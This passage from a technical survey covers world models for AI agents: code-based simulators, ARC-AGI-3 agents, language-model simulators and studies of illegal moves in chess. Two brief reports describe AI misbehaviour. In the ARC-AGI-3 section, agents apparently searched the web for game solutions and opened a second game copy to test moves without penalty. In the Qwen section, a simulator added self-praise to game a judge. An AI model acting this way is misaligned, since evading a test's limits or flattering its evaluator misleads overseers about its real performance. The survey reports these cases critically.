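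p(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Here pᵢ is the probability that program i gives to a possible next observation, and θᵢ is the program's weight. Suppose the player presses left while standing against a wall. These numbers are invented:

| Horizontal speed | Program 1, "left means −2" (weight 1) | Program 2, "walls stop the player" (weight 2) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
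| −2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 | 0.9 |

The program with the higher weight dominates, so the model predicts that the player stays put. Away from walls, program 2 gives every speed the same probability, which cancels out of the product and leaves program 1's prediction unchanged. The language model writes the small programs from short stretches of recorded play, a standard optimiser fits the weights to the data, and the system deletes programs whose weights are close to zero. Adding a new rule therefore doesn't require rewriting the old ones.

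Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, after a demonstration of less than a minute and at most 3,000 further steps of play. A *Pong* game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points.

| Agent | *Pong* | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing each action | −20.0 | 0 |
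| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World lost at *Pong*, but it was the only method to collect the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it did so again on a rearranged level it had never seen. Its programs read a list of objects with positions and speeds, not pixels. The object detector was so unreliable that the researchers had to patch it by hand for each game, so they tested only two games.

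### Ten games against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Lehrach and colleagues ran the widest test of the approach on board and card games. They used ten games, four of which they invented so that the language model could not have seen the source code in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs, and MCTS chose each move after running 1,000 simulations inside the program. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly, given the same English rules and five recorded games. Each pairing played 100 matches with the program moving first and 100 with it moving second.

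In the table, accuracy is the share of correct predictions on 10,000 moves from games that the repair loop had not used. Where two figures appear, the first is for matches in which the program moved first. The results for the last three games are average payoffs.

| Game | Calls to write the program | Accuracy | Program's result | Matches Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 100% | Won 5% and 0%, drew the rest | 0 and 0 |
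| Connect Four | 2.0 | 100% | Won 100% and 100% | 2 and 1 |
| Backgammon | 16.8 | 99.9% | Won 100% and 100% | 100 and 100 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 2.4 | 100% | Won 89% and 93% | 0 and 0 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 5.2 | 100% | Won 100% and 100% | 92 and 97 |
| Quadranto (new) | 6.0 | 100% | Won 91% and 75% | 16 and 0 |
| Hand of War (new) | 144.0 | 98.1% | Won 35% and 33%, lost 56% and 62% | 16 and 0 |
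| Bargaining | 23.0 | 98.3% | 8.9 against 3.3, and 8.8 against 4.7 | 0 and 1 |
| Leduc poker | 4.4 | 99.8% | −0.03 and +1.55 | 0 and 0 |
| Gin rummy | 500.0 | 74.6% | +120.5 and +123.0 | 99 and 100 |

Lehrach and colleagues count nine of the ten games as wins or ties, with Hand of War as the exception. A player forfeits by making an illegal move or failing to answer in time, and the arena does not provide a list of legal moves. Gemini forfeited every backgammon match and nearly every match of generalized chess and gin rummy (last column). Those results are good evidence that a program prevents illegal moves, but they don't show whether it also plays better. Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence of stronger play, because Gemini made almost no illegal moves there and still lost about 90% or more of its matches.

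In games where all the pieces were visible, the programs here took between 2 and 17 language-model calls on average, although Lou and colleagues stopped at a checker because they considered a full world model too onerous for complex games. A program that passes its tests can still play badly. In backgammon, search using such a program lost more than 90% of matches to the same search running on the true game code.

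A language model can also write a function that estimates how good a position is, so the search doesn't have to play every simulation to the end. This helped only in generalized tic-tac-toe and Bargaining. Lehrach and colleagues also tried training a small neural network by reinforcement learning inside the program to choose moves without search. This version beat or matched Gemini in the nine games they tried, but it usually lost to the version that searched in games with no hidden information.

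### Guessing the hidden cards

In five of the ten games, each player sees only part of the state. To simulate these games, the search has to assume something about the hidden part, so the version of MCTS for them draws a possible hidden state at the start of each simulation. In a three-card game with a jack, a queen and a king, a player holding the king would assume the opponent has the queen in some simulations and the jack in others. The search then averages the results over positions that look the same to the player.

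The language model therefore writes one more function, which takes everything a player has seen and done and returns a complete history that would explain it, including the deal and the opponent's moves. A unit test replays that history through the program. If the replay produces the player's exact observations and actions, the history is possible. Every state in the replay comes from the program's own rules, so the search never starts from a position those rules could not produce.

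The tests do not check whether the guesses are likely. Leduc poker is played with two jacks, two queens and two kings, so a player holding a king should expect the opponent to hold a jack or a queen four times in five. A function that always guessed a jack would pass the tests up to the showdown. The method also ignores betting, so a raise doesn't make a strong hand seem more probable. Lehrach and colleagues argue that knowing which hidden states are possible is already very informative, since the player's observations usually rule out most of them.

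In the main experiments, the five recorded games include the hidden cards, which an agent learning a game online would not see. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which the recordings contain only one player's view. They dropped the tests that need hidden information, kept the replay test, and added a check that random games run to an end without crashing. Accuracy fell. In Bargaining, for example, the guessed histories reproduced the player's view in 67% of new cases, down from 100%. The program still beat or matched Gemini in most matches, and in Hand of War it did better than the version trained on recordings that include the hidden cards.

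### Why gin rummy failed

Gin rummy is the only game for which the loop never produced a working program. After 500 calls, the best versions passed 78% of the tests built from the recorded games and 75% of the tests on new games. The function that guesses hidden cards did worse, at 59% and 54%.

Most of the difficulty lies in how a round ends. A player "knocks" and lays down groups of matching cards one at a time. The opponent may then add cards to those groups, and both players count the points in their leftover cards. The knocker is penalized if their count is at least as high as the opponent's. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the failure to this chain of steps, which five recorded games rarely cover in full. Random play probably made the problem worse, since random players seldom collect a hand good enough to knock.

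The program forfeited 94% of its gin rummy matches against an opponent that ran the same search on the true rules. It also lost by a small margin, on average, to an opponent that moved at random. It beat Gemini by a large margin only because Gemini almost never completed a game.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Lehrach and colleagues gave the language model the rules in English. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the agent gets neither the rules nor the goal. It sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided text, numbers and familiar symbols, so a language model can't rely on what it has read about keys or traffic lights.

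In one game, clicking a cell moves its colour one step through a fixed sequence, and nearby coloured squares show the colour each cell must reach. The player has to work this out by clicking. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper about another agent that writes programs for these games, the benchmark has 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 games for official evaluations and 55 for a private competition.

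The score measures how many actions an agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. For each completed level it is

min((human actions / agent actions)², 1.15)

and it is zero for a level the agent doesn't finish. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has six levels, so that the weights add up to 21. An agent matches the human count on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many actions on level 4, and then gets stuck. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 21, or 33%. At human pace on level 4 as well, it would have scored 48%. A game's score can't exceed the share of the total weight that the agent has completed.

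Only actions in the game count toward the score, so an agent can reason, write code and run simulations without penalty. This suits a code world model, because the agent can make its mistakes inside its own program. In March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

### An agent that keeps its own simulator

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reported in May that a fairly simple system had raised the score on the public games to 58.12%. The system uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can edit files and run programs. The agent starts with three nearly empty Python files: one for reading the state from the grid and redrawing it, one for the rules, and one for planning. The prompts contain nothing specific to any game.

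As the agent plays, it fills in these files and runs a verifier that checks whether the program reproduces every frame observed so far. When the agent has a plan, another program executes it one action at a time and compares each new frame with the prediction. It stops at the first difference, so a wrong rule wastes one action instead of a whole plan. The controlling script also repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify the code, because many programs can fit a handful of observations, and a short general rule is more likely to hold on the next level than a list of special cases.

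The agent finished 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.4 it finished 8 and scored 41.29%. It had one attempt at each game, and the results were uneven. In one game GPT-5.5 used 1,586 actions on the first level without finishing it. In another, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 only 57.8%. Rodionov suspects that the agent settles on a wrong model too early and keeps refining it when it should test an alternative.

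Rodionov also found that earlier versions of the test setup leaked information. An agent could find out a game's real name and search the web for it, and in one run it appears to have downloaded outside material. Another agent seems to have opened a second copy of a game to try out moves without penalty. Rodionov closed these gaps and discarded the affected results. The games were still public, though, and Rodionov had used one of them for most of the development. It also remained unclear which parts of the system mattered. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) examines that question.

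### OPINE-World: separating the player from the programmer

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) divides the work between two language-model agents, one that plays the game and one that writes and repairs the program. They work in separate contexts, so the player receives the current world model and a summary of the evidence but not the long record of the programming sessions.

The agents share notes in English about objects, possible rules and possible goals, including ideas still too uncertain to put into code. They also share the Python program and a table of how often each type of object reacted in each way to each action. The games are deterministic, so if the same action seems to have different effects, the model must be missing something.

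Take a player piece that moved right on six attempts and stayed still on four. The system scores the uncertainty of a group of observations as

1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (number of observations + 1)

which gives 1 − 6/11, or 0.45. If the program now distinguishes between moves into open space and moves into a wall, the group splits into two consistent ones with scores of 1 − 6/7 = 0.14 and 1 − 4/5 = 0.20. The player agent can treat this reaction as understood and spend its actions on objects with higher scores.

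When the program agrees with every observation, the player uses it to plan towards the presumed goal or to set up an experiment. A successful plan finishes the level, and a failed one gives the programmer a counterexample to use in repairing the rules.

| System | Score | Games finished | Levels finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 1.5% | – | – |
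| Rodionov's agent, GPT-5.5 (a separate run) | 63.7% | 14 of 25 | 146 of 183 |
| OPINE-World, Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 20 of 25 | 160 of 183 |
| OPINE-World, GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 21 of 25 | 176 of 183 |

Without the table of reactions, OPINE-World with Opus 4.8 scored 58.2% and finished 12 games. Courtis and colleagues looked at nine games in which the versions with and without the table differed. The programs reproduced nearly all the effects that the agents had observed, 99.9% with the table and 96.4% without it. But the agent with the table had discovered 920 distinct effects, while the agent without it had discovered only 449. The language model could write down almost any rule it had evidence for, but it found less evidence without the table to guide it.

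The English notes seem to matter too. In five games, with one run each and less reasoning effort, the average score fell from 55.8% to 17.2% without them. With only the code comments kept, it was 37.7%. Five single runs are too few to trust the exact figures, but a plausible explanation for the drop is that the code contains only one rule, so a later session can't tell from the code alone which alternatives were still open.

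Courtis and colleagues also compared OPINE-World with WorldCoder on small puzzles, giving both systems a ready-made description of the state. Both mastered the easiest puzzles, but WorldCoder failed on two tasks that involved unlocking doors and moving objects, and on a box-pushing puzzle with three boxes, because its general-purpose search ran out of time. OPINE-World's programmer also writes a planner for each world, which made those searches manageable.

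### Cost

One objection is that writing and repairing programs uses a lot of computation. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes the substantial cost of repeatedly writing, refining and running simulators. On ARC-AGI-3, Courtis and colleagues put the cost per game at about $693 for OPINE-World with GPT-5.5 and $744 for Rodionov's agent, though most people solve these games in a few minutes. Rodionov reports that a $200 monthly subscription covered two to eight games a week, so the price depends heavily on how one buys the computation. Under a two-hour limit, NVIDIA's NOOA agent scored 50.2% at a reported $18 per game, while OPINE-World had reached 38.9% after two hours.

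As with hand-written PDDL rules, the agent does this work only once per environment, but that helps little if it plays the game only once. Serapio and colleagues try to reduce the initial work. They trained a model with only 3 billion parameters to write game programs, first on correct examples and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on automatic tests. After training, it wrote more valid programs, but games with hidden information remained hard.

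### Worlds too open to write down

The other objection is that most environments are not like board games. Rodionov acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3 is far simpler than the real world, since its games are discrete, deterministic and visually abstract. OPINE-World relies on the games being deterministic. In a world with real randomness, the same action may have two different effects by chance, and the system would look for a missing rule that doesn't exist.

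Replaying old observations also cannot guarantee that a program will be right about situations the agent has never met. Courtis and colleagues gave OPINE-World's programmer a fixed record of one game and repeated the experiment five times. On new random moves, the resulting programs predicted the complete next state 83.9% of the time on average.

Supporters of the approach think a program can leave some things out. PoE-World predicts probabilities, so it can leave details uncertain, such as exactly how a character lands after a jump. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes code models of websites, which treat a site as a set of pages and states with definite rules for moving between them. Many of an office agent's tasks have this structure.

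For richer scenes, *Code World Model* (2026) combines the two types of model. A coding agent keeps the state and rules of an open visual world in a program, and a learned video model turns that state into realistic images, so the program doesn't need code for details such as how light falls on a table. A robot instead has to work out the state from images. PoE-World needed a hand-patched object detector for this, and the household agent of Albinhassan and colleagues needed a separate exploration phase for every task.

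## The case for leaving the rules inside the language model

Much of the work in the last two approaches goes into turning an environment into triples or code that a program can read. Some researchers think this is unnecessary because a capable language model already holds a usable model of its environment in its weights, or can acquire one with more training. The agent can then be a direct policy, which chooses actions without consulting a separate symbolic model.

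The argument starts from how language models learn. Pretraining teaches them to predict the next token of a text, and many texts record what somebody did and what happened next. In the record of a household game, the player types "open fridge 1" and the game replies with the contents of the fridge. To predict the command, a model has to learn what a player would do there, which is a policy. To predict the reply, it has to learn

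p(next observation | earlier observations and actions)

which is a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that one training objective covers both, without separate networks. How good the resulting world model is remains an empirical question, especially given the reporting bias in written text.

### RAP: one language model in two roles

In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced RAP (Reasoning via Planning), an early system built on this idea. RAP uses the same language model inside MCTS to evaluate actions and to predict their results, with a different prompt for each. In Blocksworld, a state describes which block is on which. When the search reaches the end of a branch, the system lists the possible next actions, the language model predicts what each one changes, and the system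 updates the description. An action's reward combines the probability the language model gives it with the number of goal conditions the new state meets.

| Method | 2-step problems | 4-step | 6-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 33B writes the plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes the plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA 33B with RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

With search, the weaker model beat a much stronger one that planned without it. But RAP kept some of the rules outside the language model. A program used the Blocksworld rules to generate the valid actions in each state, so the language model had to predict effects but never check preconditions. RAP also did much worse on longer plans. In the harder of two test settings, RAP with the larger Llama 2 70B and ten rounds of search solved 74% of 6-step problems and 9% of 12-step problems.

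RAP's main attraction was that it could be applied to many kinds of problem. For school maths problems, Hao and colleagues defined the state as the values worked out so far and an action as the next sub-question. RAP solved 49% of them, compared with 29% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, though a majority vote over ten ordinary attempts reached 47%.

### How accurately language models predict the next state

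A search inside a language model depends on the states the model predicts. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested these predictions. They recorded 76,369 transitions from 31 small text games, each built around a scientific or everyday idea such as mixing paint. GPT-4 had to write the next state, given the complete current state as a structured list of objects and properties, the action, and one or two examples. In most conditions it also received the game's rules in English. The test sample had 2,954 transitions, with up to ten that changed the state and ten that did not for each type of action.

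GPT-4 predicted at most 59.9% of the state-changing transitions correctly. It reached 77.1% on an action's direct effects, such as a tap being on after "turn on sink", but only 49.7% on changes that follow by themselves, such as a cup in the sink filling with water. Its errors were concentrated in properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. On a sample from five games where GPT-4 did especially badly, four of the researchers averaged 80% and GPT-4 averaged 49%.

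Even without the written rules, the model's best score on state-changing transitions was 54.1%, which supports the idea that it already held many of them. But errors accumulate, so if each step is right 59.9% of the time, ten steps in a row are all right less than 1% of the time.

Training a small model on the same data did not solve the problem. *RLVR-World* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, and the model correctly predicted 83.7% of the unchanged states but only 33.8% of the changed ones.

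Environments with simpler rules gave much better results. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had newer models predict the environment's next reply and whether the task was complete, and counted only exact matches as correct. They also fine-tuned small models on tens of thousands of recorded episodes.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
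| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 79.1% |

At the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ALFWorld, ten steps in a row would all be right about 99% of the time. Li and colleagues also tested long sequences directly by letting seven agents play inside the fine-tuned model, then replaying their actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as the agents did when they played in the real environment. In WebShop the figure was 67%, mainly because the model could not reproduce the shop's varied search results. A caveat to the ALFWorld result is that the model received the full starting state, which an agent seldom has.

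Such a model can also check an agent's actions without anyone writing the rules. In WebShop, buying an item ends the episode, so the agent first asked the model whether the purchase would succeed and kept shopping if the model predicted failure. With up to four checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 65% of tasks, up from 61%, and GPT-5 completed 53.8%, up from 51.0%. With up to 50 checks, most of these gains disappeared.

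### Reinforcement World Model Learning

The fine-tuned predictor is a separate model from the agent. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) puts both abilities in one model, by training the agent to predict what its own actions will do. The method, RWML, works as follows:

1. The untrained agent attempts each training task several times, and the system splits the records into examples of the form (history, action, next observation).
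2. The system drops most of the examples that are easy to predict.
3. The language model reads a history and an action, reasons in text, and predicts the next observation.
4. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, compares the prediction with what happened. The reward is 1 if the two are close enough and 0 otherwise.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn more reward.

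The training needs no expert demonstrations and no signal about whether the agent completed its task. Success rose from 13.0% to 32.6% on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5 7B, and from 31.9% to 38.8% on τ² Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, with Qwen3 8B. After ordinary reinforcement learning on task success, the agent reached 87.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 81.0% without the prediction stage, and 43.7% on τ² Bench, compared with 38.0%.

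The share of "invalid or inefficient" actions in ALFWorld fell from 59.30% to 39.45%. That measure counts formatting errors together with commands the game allows, such as "look" and "examine", so the drop doesn't show how many fewer invalid actions the agent attempted. A clearer measure is the share of τ² Bench tool calls with invented tool names or wrong arguments, which fell from 24.90% to 8.84%.

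It is tempting to conclude that the agent learned the rules and so broke them less often. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this explanation by corrupting the training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B in the normal way. A second copy earned its reward for matching an observation from an unrelated moment, and a third got its reward by coin flip. These are the ALFWorld results when the prompt lists the admissible actions:

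| Training reward | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Steps with no executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 63.3% |
| Matching the true next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 19.4% |
| Matching an unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.3% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 19.5% |

The copy trained on wrong answers became worse at predicting the environment, but it solved three times as many tasks as the untrained model and had the fewest failed actions. Without the list, the normally trained copy solved 9.0% of tasks, while the other two trained copies solved 14.5% and 14.3%. All three compared more options in their reasoning and got stuck in loops less often than the untrained model, which probably explains much of the gain.

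The RWML experiments also included a control that rewarded only correct formatting, and it raised ALFWorld success only from 13.0% to 15.1%. It is unclear why this control helped so little when a coin flip helped so much. Both results come from one small model, and larger models may make better use of what they learn about the environment.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, describes the largest attempt to train a language model as a simulator. Its two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, simulate seven kinds of environment: tool servers, web search, command-line terminals, software projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For phones, websites and desktops, the models read and write a text description of the screen.

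Training used more than ten million recorded interactions. It began with next-token prediction, then used worked examples of reasoning about what an environment will return. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with rewards mostly from a language-model judge and partly from automatic checks.

To measure the result, the team built a benchmark of 2,170 predictions from real runs of strong agents. A judge model compares each prediction with what the environment returned and scores its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The average score is on a scale from 0 to 100.

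| Model | Before simulator training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 35 billion parameters | 47.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen, 397 billion parameters | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | – |

The larger model scored highest, but only half a point above a general model with no such training. The smaller model's gain is more impressive. Web search was the hardest environment for every model, with a best score of 37.8. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities during training.

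These scores are only weak evidence that the simulations are good enough to use, so the team also trained agents inside them. An agent trained in 4,000 simulated office-style environments improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of real tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general Qwen model as the simulator, the agent gained 1.3 points on the first benchmark and none on the second. The simulations become less faithful when the simulator isn't given a detailed starting state.

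Simulator training also improved the smaller model as an agent. After learning only to predict single replies, with no practice at using tools, its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 62.3% to 71.3% on a test of tool use. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. The trained model predicted that the server checks recipients before it looks up where to send the mail, so it added the list's addresses to the recipient table, which solved the problem. The untrained model predicted the opposite order and ran out of time. The explicit predictions in the trained model's reasoning were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the untrained model. This difference in accuracy is better evidence of learned rules than a higher task score alone, but the experiment had no control with corrupted targets like the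 one Che and colleagues ran.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

The Qwen Team also cites a mathematical result in support of this approach. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
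- The agent receives a goal and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short.

Under these conditions, anyone who can query the agent can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

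|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a drawer sometimes sticks, and the agent will pull its handle 100 times. You could let the agent choose between the goal of opening the drawer at most 60 times and the goal of opening it more than 60 times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so its choice shows whether the drawer opens more or less than about 60% of the time. Repeating the question with other numbers narrows down the probability, so the agent's policy must contain that information.

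For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 sub-goals gives an error of at most 0.07. With 11 sub-goals, the bound is 0.24. Even for the first agent, the error for a rare event with a probability of 0.01 can be as large as 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent represents the event as possible.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, and showed that it also holds for less general agents.

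The theorem derives an agent's knowledge from its competence, so it does not by itself show that a particular language model knows the rules of a particular kitchen. One would first have to show that the agent does nearly as well as possible on every goal in that kitchen, and such an agent would hardly need help. If an agent always fails at even one achievable goal, δ = 1 and the bound becomes infinite. In tests in a random environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues could still recover the transitions with a low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals. This is encouraging, but it is an experimental result from a tiny environment.

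The theorem also does not show that the agent uses its internal model to plan. It does not apply to agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action, since even a perfect agent of this kind can reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues themselves count the result as an argument for building agents with explicit models, because avoiding an explicit model saves no work if the agent has to learn a model anyway.

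### Writing, inspecting and repairing the rules

The best argument for leaving the rules in the language model is that nobody has to write them. The PDDL rules that GPT-4 drafted for Guan and colleagues needed many corrections, and OPINE-World's programs took a lot of resources to write. A language model can also directly read a customer's complaint or a cluttered phone screen, neither of which has an obvious list of predicates. In tests by Albinhassan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved most of the VirtualHome tasks without rules or a planner. Improving the language model also improves the agent in every environment at once, and frontier models now solve many formal planning problems unaided.

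The first reply, which Kambhampati and colleagues make about plans, is that no particular prediction is guaranteed to be correct, however accurate the model is on average. The errors are also likely to come when an agent is making mistakes and most needs a correct answer. Li and colleagues found that their simulator was less reliable with weak agents, whose actions strayed from those in its training data.

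A model in the weights is also hard to inspect. A language model trained as a simulator predicts what the agent will see, which may differ from what changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change the state without any informative output. A symbolic model removes the file from its list of facts, where anyone can check it, but a language model has to infer from the history that the file is gone. During training, the Qwen Team's simulator also learned to add self-praise to its predictions, such as a remark that the operation had succeeded, because this raised the judge's score. The team had to add safeguards to prevent this.

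Wrong rules are even harder to repair in a language model. Someone who finds a wrong heating rule in a PDDL file can edit that one rule, but correcting a language model usually means more training, which can damage what it already knew. In the RWML experiments, training Qwen2.5 7B to reproduce ALFWorld's replies word for word lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 77.3% to 67.2%. RWML itself lowered the score less, to 74.9%.

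## Does grounding reduce invalid actions?

Supporters of all five approaches expect their agents to attempt fewer invalid actions, but most of the experiments described so far measured completed tasks instead. The few studies that counted invalid actions suggest that grounding reduces them. Invalid actions almost disappear when a system checks every action against correct rules, but the reduction is smaller and less certain when the system only gives the language model information to read.

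### Illegal moves in chess without grounding

Language models have read a great deal about chess, and a program can check any chess move exactly, so the game shows how well a model follows rules it should already know. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on 1,500 positions, 500 of each of these kinds:

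- Familiar positions, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. Most are well-known openings.
- Positions after ten random legal moves by each side, if the database doesn't contain them.
- Random placements, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move, with no list of legal moves and no second attempt. These are the shares of illegal moves:

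| Model | Familiar | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT rows are for moves written as two squares, such as e2e4, and the other two rows are for standard chess notation. In standard notation, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning each made illegal moves in at least 70% of the random placements.

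The rules of chess are the same in every position, so Pleiss and colleagues argue that a player who knows them should become slower in strange positions but not less accurate. They conclude that the models don't apply the rules systematically. They tested no people on these positions, though, and the player to move is in check in 54% of the random placements, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. A player in check may only make moves that end the check, so most ordinary moves become illegal. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random placements with a check and 0.9% of those without one, so nearly all of its errors came from overlooking or mishandling a check. Checks explain less of the result for weaker models. Among positions without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7% in positions reached by random moves to 51.7% in random placements.

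Newer models seldom make illegal moves in complete games. A public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes the share of moves that were legal on the first attempt. Subtracting that share from 100% gives these figures:

| Model | Games | Illegal first attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | 13 | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 61 | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | 11 | 1.8% |
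| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 20 | 6.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 214 | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 369 | 46.2% |

The top three models were released between September and November 2026 and make roughly one illegal attempt in every 50 to 500 moves. Some of these figures rest on very few games. Complete games also begin in familiar positions, which may be why GPT-5's 8.1% falls between its rates for familiar positions and positions after random moves. The newest model Pleiss and colleagues tested dates from February 2026, so current models may handle random placements much better than the ones they tested.

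Small models do far worse in a game that cannot have appeared in their training data. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) introduced a new strategy game and tested two models on it, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. When the models answered in free text, about 98% of their decisions were malformed or illegal.

### Knowledge stored as Python classes

*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares the number of invalid actions across several methods. Its own method, OCM, is a compromise between a full code world model and a collection of loose notes. The agent keeps its knowledge in two sets of Python files. Object classes describe the things in the environment, including their states and what can be done with them. Procedure files contain lessons, such as how to recover from a misplaced ingredient, and each one has to import and use the object classes. The agent updates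 both after every episode:

1. A language model reads the record of the episode and plans what to add or change. It should keep general facts, such as that closed containers must be opened first, and drop incidental ones, such as that a particular cabinet was closed.
2. It reads the existing code that the plan affects and writes new code.
3. The system runs every procedure file against the new object classes. If one crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to three attempts in all.
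4. The system saves the update only if everything runs.

During a task, the agent's prompt lists the names of the classes and functions with short descriptions, and the agent can ask to read the code behind them. It never runs this code to check an action, so in the potato example it might read that a container must be open before anything can come out, but it could still try to reach into the closed fridge.

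The tests used GPT-4.1 mini on 149 ScienceWorld tasks and on 117 tasks from PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting. In PlanCraft, the agent moves items between numbered slots, smelts them, or declares that the target can't be made. After solving a task that asks for pink glazed terracotta, the agent wrote a class for the intermediate item, pink terracotta, with a function that checks whether the right ingredients are in the right slots.

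OCM had the lowest average number of invalid actions per task on both benchmarks. The seven other methods included ReAct, Reflexion (which writes a reflection after a failure and tries again), WorldCoder and WALL-E. For PlanCraft, the researchers also removed parts of OCM and counted again:

| Version | Invalid actions | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3 | 8.8 |
| Without object classes | 6 | 9.5 |
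| Without procedure files | 33 | 9.7 |
| Without the test run before saving | 4 | 6.5 |

These counts are probably totals for all 117 tasks, since a task allows at most 30 steps. If so, about 0.3% of the full system's actions were invalid, and about 2.9% were invalid without the procedure files. The researchers credit the low count to the shared object classes, which make preconditions explicit. But removing those classes added only three invalid actions, which could be chance, while removing the written lessons added thirty.

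The comparison with WorldCoder and WALL-E is weaker evidence than it looks. WorldCoder's original method didn't work in these environments, so the researchers changed it to write its program after each episode and put the program in the prompt as advice. They had WALL-E extract rules once every 100 episodes, so it probably had no learned rules for most of the 149 ScienceWorld tasks or the 117 PlanCraft tasks. Both agents also took about twice as many steps as OCM in PlanCraft, which gave them more chances to take an invalid action.

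### Learned knowledge against hand-written rules

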